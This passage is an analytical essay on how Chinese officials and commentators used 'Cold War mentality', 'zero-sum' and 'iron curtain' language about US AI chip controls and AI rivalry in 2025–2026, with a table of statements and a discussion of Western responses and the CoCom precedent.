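The Chinese version of Guo's answer is milder still. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) reports that he objected to people spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) about AI. The reporter had asked about Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as well as Amodei, so Guo was at least partly answering a question about slowing AI down, and only some of the essay was about containing China. The same Sunday, Donald Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". That is a clear statement of a zero-sum view, but Guo's reported remarks do not mention it.

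On 15 September a reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China rated the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. He replied that China took such risks seriously and had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. According to *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026), he said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He again did not use "Cold War mentality" or "zero-sum game". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, told the Associated Press that an obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to computing power.

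### Talks and an "iron curtain"

Guo spoke ten days before Trump and Xi planned to meet in the United States. During trade talks shortly before that meeting, the two governments held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

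China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, described the talks in a Newsweek interview published on 30 September. He urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called the technology a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also put the zero-sum complaint in plain words, as advice rather than an accusation, saying the relationship should be a race to catch up with one another, "not a wrestle in which one either wins or loses".

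"Iron curtain" is Winston Churchill's name for the line that divided Europe after 1945, so Xie still used some Cold War language. He had probably used the phrase in a speech to American business leaders on 17 June, since 铁幕 ("iron curtain") is among the keywords of the Chinese Embassy in the US's *谢锋：人工智能不能野蛮生长、跑马圈地* (2026). People's Daily warned of an AI "iron curtain" in July, just before the Shanghai conference. It also criticised "oil thinking", in which countries hoard computing power and data as scarce goods, and recommended sharing them like water, according to InternetUA's *Загроза “залізної завіси” у сфері ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. A month earlier, Washington had asked American developers to limit access to their most powerful models.

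US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments were starting a new round of talks and building the warning channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

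Meanwhile, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had issued another chip rule, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train their models. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China must obtain a US licence within 90 days or face further restrictions, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction". The commerce ministry said the rule broke with the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither phrase appears in the full Chinese text of the ministry's answer, *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

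By 17 November both ministries were promising to retaliate, yet they still did not accuse Washington of a Cold War mentality, so politeness around a summit is probably not the reason. The omission is easy to explain in the November replies, which were about chips. It is harder to explain in the answers on AI rivalry, Panama and Amodei, because those questions were about rivalry or alignment. Spokespeople seem to have switched to the language of the Governance Initiative, in which AI belongs to everyone and small groups should not control it. This language suits a government that wants developing countries to join its own organisation, and it lets spokespeople criticise Washington without discussing how Washington thinks.

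On 4 December Guo Jiakun took up Xie's image, saying that building a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕) was unpopular. He was answering a question about the UN General Assembly, which had just passed, for the fourth time, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, and he welcomed the vote (Zhu and Huang, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026), an AFP story, notes that he spoke hours after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified to a Senate committee about chip smuggling. It adds that Beijing had proposed its own export controls on some Chinese AI tools, including ones capable of hacking.

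An ambassador, the party's main newspaper and a ministry spokesperson had all used "iron curtain" about technology within six months. Stock formulas usually spread this way, though a handful of uses is too few to be sure this one will last.

The table lists the main replies. The commerce ministry's entry for 17 November is based on the full text of its answer. Most of the others are based on news reports, which may leave out a sentence.

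| Date | US act or other occasion | Speaker | Phrases used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Commerce ministry | Neither |
| 14 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Guo Jiakun | Neither; "new tech Cold War" as others' concern |
| 16 May 2025 | Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips | Lin Jian | Neither |
| 18 Jul 2025 | Approval of Nvidia H20 sales | Commerce ministry | "Zero-sum mentality" |
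| 4 Jun 2026 | Closing of chip "loopholes" | He Yongqian | Neither |
| 5 Jun 2026 | Talk of US-China AI rivalry | Mao Ning | Neither; "contest and rivalry" |
| 23 Jul 2026 | US officials' remarks on Chinese AI | Lin Jian | Neither |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Planned letter to AI Opportunity Partnership members | Lin Jian | "Zero-sum mentality"; also "bloc confrontation" |
| 9 Sep 2026 | Accusations of distillation | Mao Ning | Neither |
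| 10 Sep 2026 | AI supply-chain project in Panama | Guo Jiakun | Neither; "small circles" |
| 13 Sep 2026 | Amodei's essay | Global Times editorial | "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 Sep 2026 | Amodei's essay and other calls to slow AI | Guo Jiakun | Neither; "fearmongering" |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Interview after the Trump-Xi meeting | Xie Feng | Neither; "iron curtain" |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Guo Jiakun | Neither; "economic coercion" |
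| 17 Nov 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Commerce ministry | Neither |
| 4 Dec 2026 | UN vote on peaceful uses of technology | Guo Jiakun | Neither; "technological iron curtain" |

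## How Western officials and commentators read the charge, and whether it fits

Officials in the Biden administration usually replied that they wanted to compete with China without conflict, and that their chip controls covered very little. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made this case in two speeches seven months apart, the earlier of which gives Beijing more to complain about.

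Sullivan gave the speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October chip controls, at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private policy group chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could hurt adversaries as well as keep technology from them.

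Sullivan spoke more cautiously at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 April 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, he described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. He rejected Beijing's term "technology blockade" and noted that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. He said the United States was competing with China in several fields but did not want confrontation or conflict.

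The two speeches are compatible if the restrictions stay narrow, since a government can seek the largest possible lead in a few technologies and trade freely in everything else. Some Americans thought the restrictions were too narrow. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued in a set of responses published by Brookings that the United States needed to decouple from China. Sullivan kept to his position after leaving office, telling the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the blueprint had been to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict. Donald Trump has been less careful, and his administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race," which makes the zero-sum charge harder for it to deny than it was for Sullivan.

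### A label that ends arguments

Other commentators think the charge doesn't deserve a reply because its purpose is to avoid a debate. A 2017 essay in the online magazine Taiwan Sentinel called "Cold War mentality" a "blanket term to silence and discredit". The essayist argued that Beijing assumes its rise is benevolent, so it can treat any objection to its conduct as proof of containment. The targets the essayist listed ranged from countries that disputed Beijing's claims in the South China Sea to academics who studied the links between Chinese think tanks and the intelligence services.

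But the essayist went on to compare the contest with China to the one with the Soviet Union and proudly accepted the name "Cold Warrior", which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the label is empty.

The 2018 Asia Times article called the phrase a "catchphrase" that China uses when Western countries criticise it. Its author agreed with Beijing that cooperation was the right choice but thought it disingenuous for China to present itself as harmless. The article cited the military facilities China had built on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands and the growth in the American goods deficit with China, from $347 billion in 2016 to $375 billion in 2017. In the author's view, Washington may well have a Cold War mentality, and China must "shoulder much of the blame" for it.

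The SCSP, which hosted Sullivan's first speech, has published a glossary of Chinese official phrases with one column for what leaders say and another for what they "really think". Its entry on "Cold War mentality" says the phrase presents American policy, especially treaty alliances and open talk of "strategic competition", as outdated and hostile. This reading fits the record from 2017 to 2022 well. The entry adds that the Communist Party had itself long seen the United States as an adversary but played this down when addressing foreigners. Other entries are less persuasive, such as the cynical translations of "win-win cooperation" and "mutual respect". A reader who accepted all the translations could never find a Chinese statement sincere, and that view is as hard to disprove as the belief that all criticism of China is containment.

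The Economist's China columnist, who writes as Chaguan, called "Cold War mentality" "an argument-ending insult" in *Why aren't China and America more afraid of a war?*, written soon after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Chaguan thought the phrase was unfair to the Cold War, when fear of nuclear annihilation sometimes made both sides serious enough to install hotlines and let each other's officers count warheads. Thomas Pickering, an arms control negotiator for the Kennedy administration, told Chaguan that China and the United States were trading insults partly because they had never lived through a really terrifying crisis together. By that standard, the two governments could use more of the Cold War's habits, such as the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September 2026.

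This group of critics is right about some replies, such as Hua Chunying's quoted remarks of December 2017, which did not address the accusation of technology theft. The criticism fits the replies on chips less well, because there both ministries usually left the phrase out and argued about trade.

### The phrase as evidence about Beijing

A third group studies the phrase for what it reveals about the Chinese government. Use of the phrase grew faster in Chinese editions than in English ones, and the 2020 article in Responsible Statecraft took this as a sign that the phrase belonged to a nationalist story about American aggression, told mainly to build support at home. The article also found some encouragement in the coverage, because the newspapers' writers kept asking Washington to change course and so presumably thought it might.

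The political scientist Christopher Carothers has much better evidence on what the party tells its own public. For *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* (2024), he chose four People's Daily columns on international affairs, two of which are thought to speak for the leadership. The columns ran nearly 7,000 editorials between 2004 and 2023. He read the 1,776 that discussed the United States at least four times and recorded whether each one criticised the country broadly and on what grounds.

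Carothers found three recurring stories, which were that the United States is a dangerous hegemon, that its society has poor values, and that it is in decline. All three became more common from about 2018 or 2019. In 2019 and 2020, the four columns he studied carried an editorial with at least one of these stories every 3.4 days on average. He concluded that the party wants to show that its own system works better, as well as to rally people against a foreign threat. An editorial from September 2023 turned Sullivan's metaphor against Washington, accusing it of stretching the concept of national security, building "small courtyards with high walls" and making other countries choose sides.

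Carothers did not count "Cold War mentality" itself, so his study supports the domestic reading only indirectly. He also coded the editorials himself, and another reader might have classified some differently. But the sample is large, and the changes over time make sense. Criticism fell in 2015 and 2017, when Beijing was trying to improve relations, and dipped slightly around the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023.

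Chinese readers don't simply repeat what the party tells them. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations*, compared People's Daily with Zhihu, a popular Chinese question-and-answer site, from 2011 to 2022. Both became more negative about the United States, but the newspaper borrowed Western liberal criticisms of American society and blamed the problems on democracy, while Zhihu users drew on a wider mix of political ideas.

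Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Beijing's complaints about a "Cold War mentality" prove that it fears an ideological confrontation above all. The 2002 position paper, which asked states to look past differences of ideology and social system, gives this a little support. But the defence white papers of 1998 and 2000 were mostly about alliances, missile defences and Taiwan, and a government could object to all of those without fearing American ideals.

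### Americans who partly agree

Some American critics of Washington's policy make a similar charge while rejecting much of what Beijing says about itself. One of the best-known examples is *The China Trap* (2022), which the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss wrote after a year on the State Department's policy planning staff. She argued that American politicians had become so focused on countering China that they risked losing sight of what they wanted for their own country. She also listed many of Beijing's offences, including the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the end of democratic freedoms in Hong Kong.

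Weiss explained her reasoning in The China Project's interview *An 'affirmative vision' for U.S.-China relations*. Both governments said they wanted to avoid a cold war, she said, yet each was making an all-out effort to undermine the other around the world. As an example of a reflex, she cited Washington's attempt to keep its allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded. The attempt failed, and the bank turned out to behave much like other development banks.

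She recommends that Washington make its threats conditional, so that Beijing knows which acts will bring punishment, and make its assurances conditional too. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. This is the usual advice for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it would be pointless in a zero-sum game, where restraint could not benefit both sides.

The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies, argued in *US-China AI Race* (2023) that companies and security officials were using talk of a race to resist regulation. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. China was meanwhile tightening its own antitrust enforcement against companies such as Alibaba. The institute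 also noted that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) consciously modelled itself on a 1956 Rockefeller project about Cold War strategy, so at least one influential American group has drawn the Cold War comparison itself.

Michael Klare found more borrowing of this kind in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt also chaired. In his 2021 article in The Nation, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared the commission's warnings to the old claims of a weapons "gap" with the Soviet Union. The commissioners wanted a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the one Congress passed after the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

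Klare also reports that the commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because they did not trust China and Russia to obey it. That is a Cold War argument but not a zero-sum one. Someone who rejects a treaty for fear of cheating may still believe that everyone would be better off if all sides obeyed it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Does seeking a lead make a policy zero-sum?

The fullest recent Chinese case came from a researcher, while ministry spokespeople were mostly avoiding the two phrases. On 11 October 2026 the business news outlet Yicai published an essay by Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government think tank. Li wrote that some countries were stuck in zero-sum and camp-based thinking and were applying the power logic of the Cold War to AI.

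Li accepts that competition between China and the United States is a normal part of innovation, but objects when it becomes extreme, ideological or organised into camps. Li gives two reasons why such competition is especially mistaken in AI. First, the technology is young and may move beyond large language models, so no country can count on keeping its lead. Second, dangers such as automated attacks and loss of control cross borders, so no country can make itself safe alone. Li adds that nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to their government in July 2026 to oppose threatened restrictions on Chinese open-source AI.

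Sullivan's 2022 speech is the best test of when competition becomes zero-sum. If Washington cares only about the size of its lead in chips, and Beijing only about closing it, the game is zero-sum by definition, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Under the old sliding scale, Washington wanted to stay about two generations ahead, so both countries could advance without either one losing.

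In practice Washington also cares about its own progress, so its policy is never exactly zero-sum. How it tries to widen the gap with China matters more. *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, a Quincy Institute paper, distinguishes between trying to outdo a rival and trying to remove it from the contest. It quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, who said that "if we really want to slow down China's rate of innovation", the United States would need to work with Europe. Slowing China's innovation is hard to describe as merely trying to outdo it. The paper goes too far when it counts the CHIPS Act's subsidies as exclusion, since even Chinese spokespeople said that how the United States built up its own competitiveness was its own business.

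The best American reply is that advanced chips have military uses, and military strength is relative. A missile defence is less useful against better missiles. This is a good reason to care about relative position in a few technologies, and Sullivan limited his aim to those. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the United States did not seek "winner-take-all" competition and that both economies could grow.

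The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Inevitable Rivalry* (Foreign Affairs, 2021) that all great powers, whatever their political systems, compete for power in what is "at root a zero-sum game". If he is right, the charge is accurate but loses its force as a criticism, because Beijing competes in the same way and could not stop either. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, disagrees about AI. He argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the idea of a single finish line is misleading because the United States and China are taking different paths.

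The zero-sum charge fits the American aim in advanced chips fairly well, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" even better. But it describes Biden's overall trade policy poorly.

### The chip controls and CoCom

The closest Cold War precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Through CoCom, which closed in 1994, the United States and its allies tried to slow the flow of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, explains that American interests largely determined the early list of banned goods, partly because the allies depended on American aid. By the 1980s Europe and Japan had advanced manufacturers of their own and wanted a shorter list, while the United States wanted a longer one.

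Many supporters of the present controls make the same Cold War comparison as Beijing. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a modern successor to CoCom in a piece titled "CoCom's daughter?", according to China-US Focus. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, a commentary for the Washington research group Jamestown Foundation, also calls for a new CoCom. Some strategists go beyond export controls. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, quotes Hal Brands and Aaron Friedberg urging Americans to relearn the lessons of containment. None of these writers was setting policy at the time.

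A CSIS commentator critical of the controls wrote in *The End of Export Controls* that everyone denies there is a new Cold War but that American export controls "suggest the exact opposite". The commentator thought such controls often backfire because other countries develop replacements, and cited Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

Today's situation differs from the Cold War in two large ways. First, China is far more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union was, as the Jamestown commentary acknowledges, and the United States still trades with it on a huge scale. Second, CoCom's members agreed on a common list, whereas in 2022 Washington acted largely alone and then had to negotiate with its allies, according to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology. In April 2023 Sullivan said that key allies had followed suit. The 2022 controls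 were therefore less of a bloc policy than CoCom at first, but became more like one as other governments joined.

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno think the similarities are strong enough to learn from. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), they found that control regimes tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and encourages members to defect. They also found that CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues instead that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, though it also names enforcement as the main difficulty.

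Their point about growth fits the chip controls. Washington began with certain chips and the means of making them, and by November 2026 it was also regulating who could rent computing power in Malaysia and Brazil. "Cold War" fairly describes the method and the precedent that supporters have in mind, but it is still wrong as a description of the whole economic relationship.

### China's own controls

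China restricts exports too. Sullivan said in 2023 that it processed more than 80 per cent of critical minerals. In October 2025 Beijing threatened to tighten its controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff in response. The Chinese rules were to cover some goods that foreign companies made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Beijing calls similar US rules "long-arm jurisdiction".

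China's drive for technological self-reliance raises a similar problem. The SCSP glossary claims that Beijing began trying to make the world more dependent on China, and China less dependent on the world, many years before American "decoupling". The Spectator's *Beijing's thriving Cold War mindset*, a British commentary from March 2023, makes the same point about timing and concludes that the Cold War mentality is flourishing in the Chinese leadership's compound.

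Beijing's defenders can answer that its newest controls are a response. The podcast page for EIG's *The US-China Trade War* (2025) summarises research on China's economic weapons by Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown University professor, and Andrew Polk. They found that Chinese officials used to rely on basic trade incentives and sanctions, but since the trade war of Trump's first term have been building new legal and regulatory tools in case of another provocation. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, also says that China did not start the crisis of October 2025. The order was similar for AI in 2026. The US Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June, and a month later Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese models, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI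 dominance has echoes of the Cold War*.

Both accounts can be true, because they concern different policies. China's pursuit of self-reliance began before the American controls, so they can't have caused it, though they have surely strengthened the case for it. China's recent export controls look much more like retaliation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society has remarked that each side fears the other's chokepoints, the goods that a rival needs and can't easily get elsewhere. That fear is enough to make both governments behave the same way, even if neither believes that only one side can win.

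China's controls weaken any complaint that restricting exports is wrong in itself, but Beijing objects mainly to the purpose and breadth of American controls. The rare-earth controls weaken Beijing's objection to blocs less, because China did not need allies to impose them. Li Yan's essay includes a call for the major powers to show restraint in competition but does not mention China's controls on rare earths or any other exports, so it is unclear whether Li would expect Beijing to give them up.
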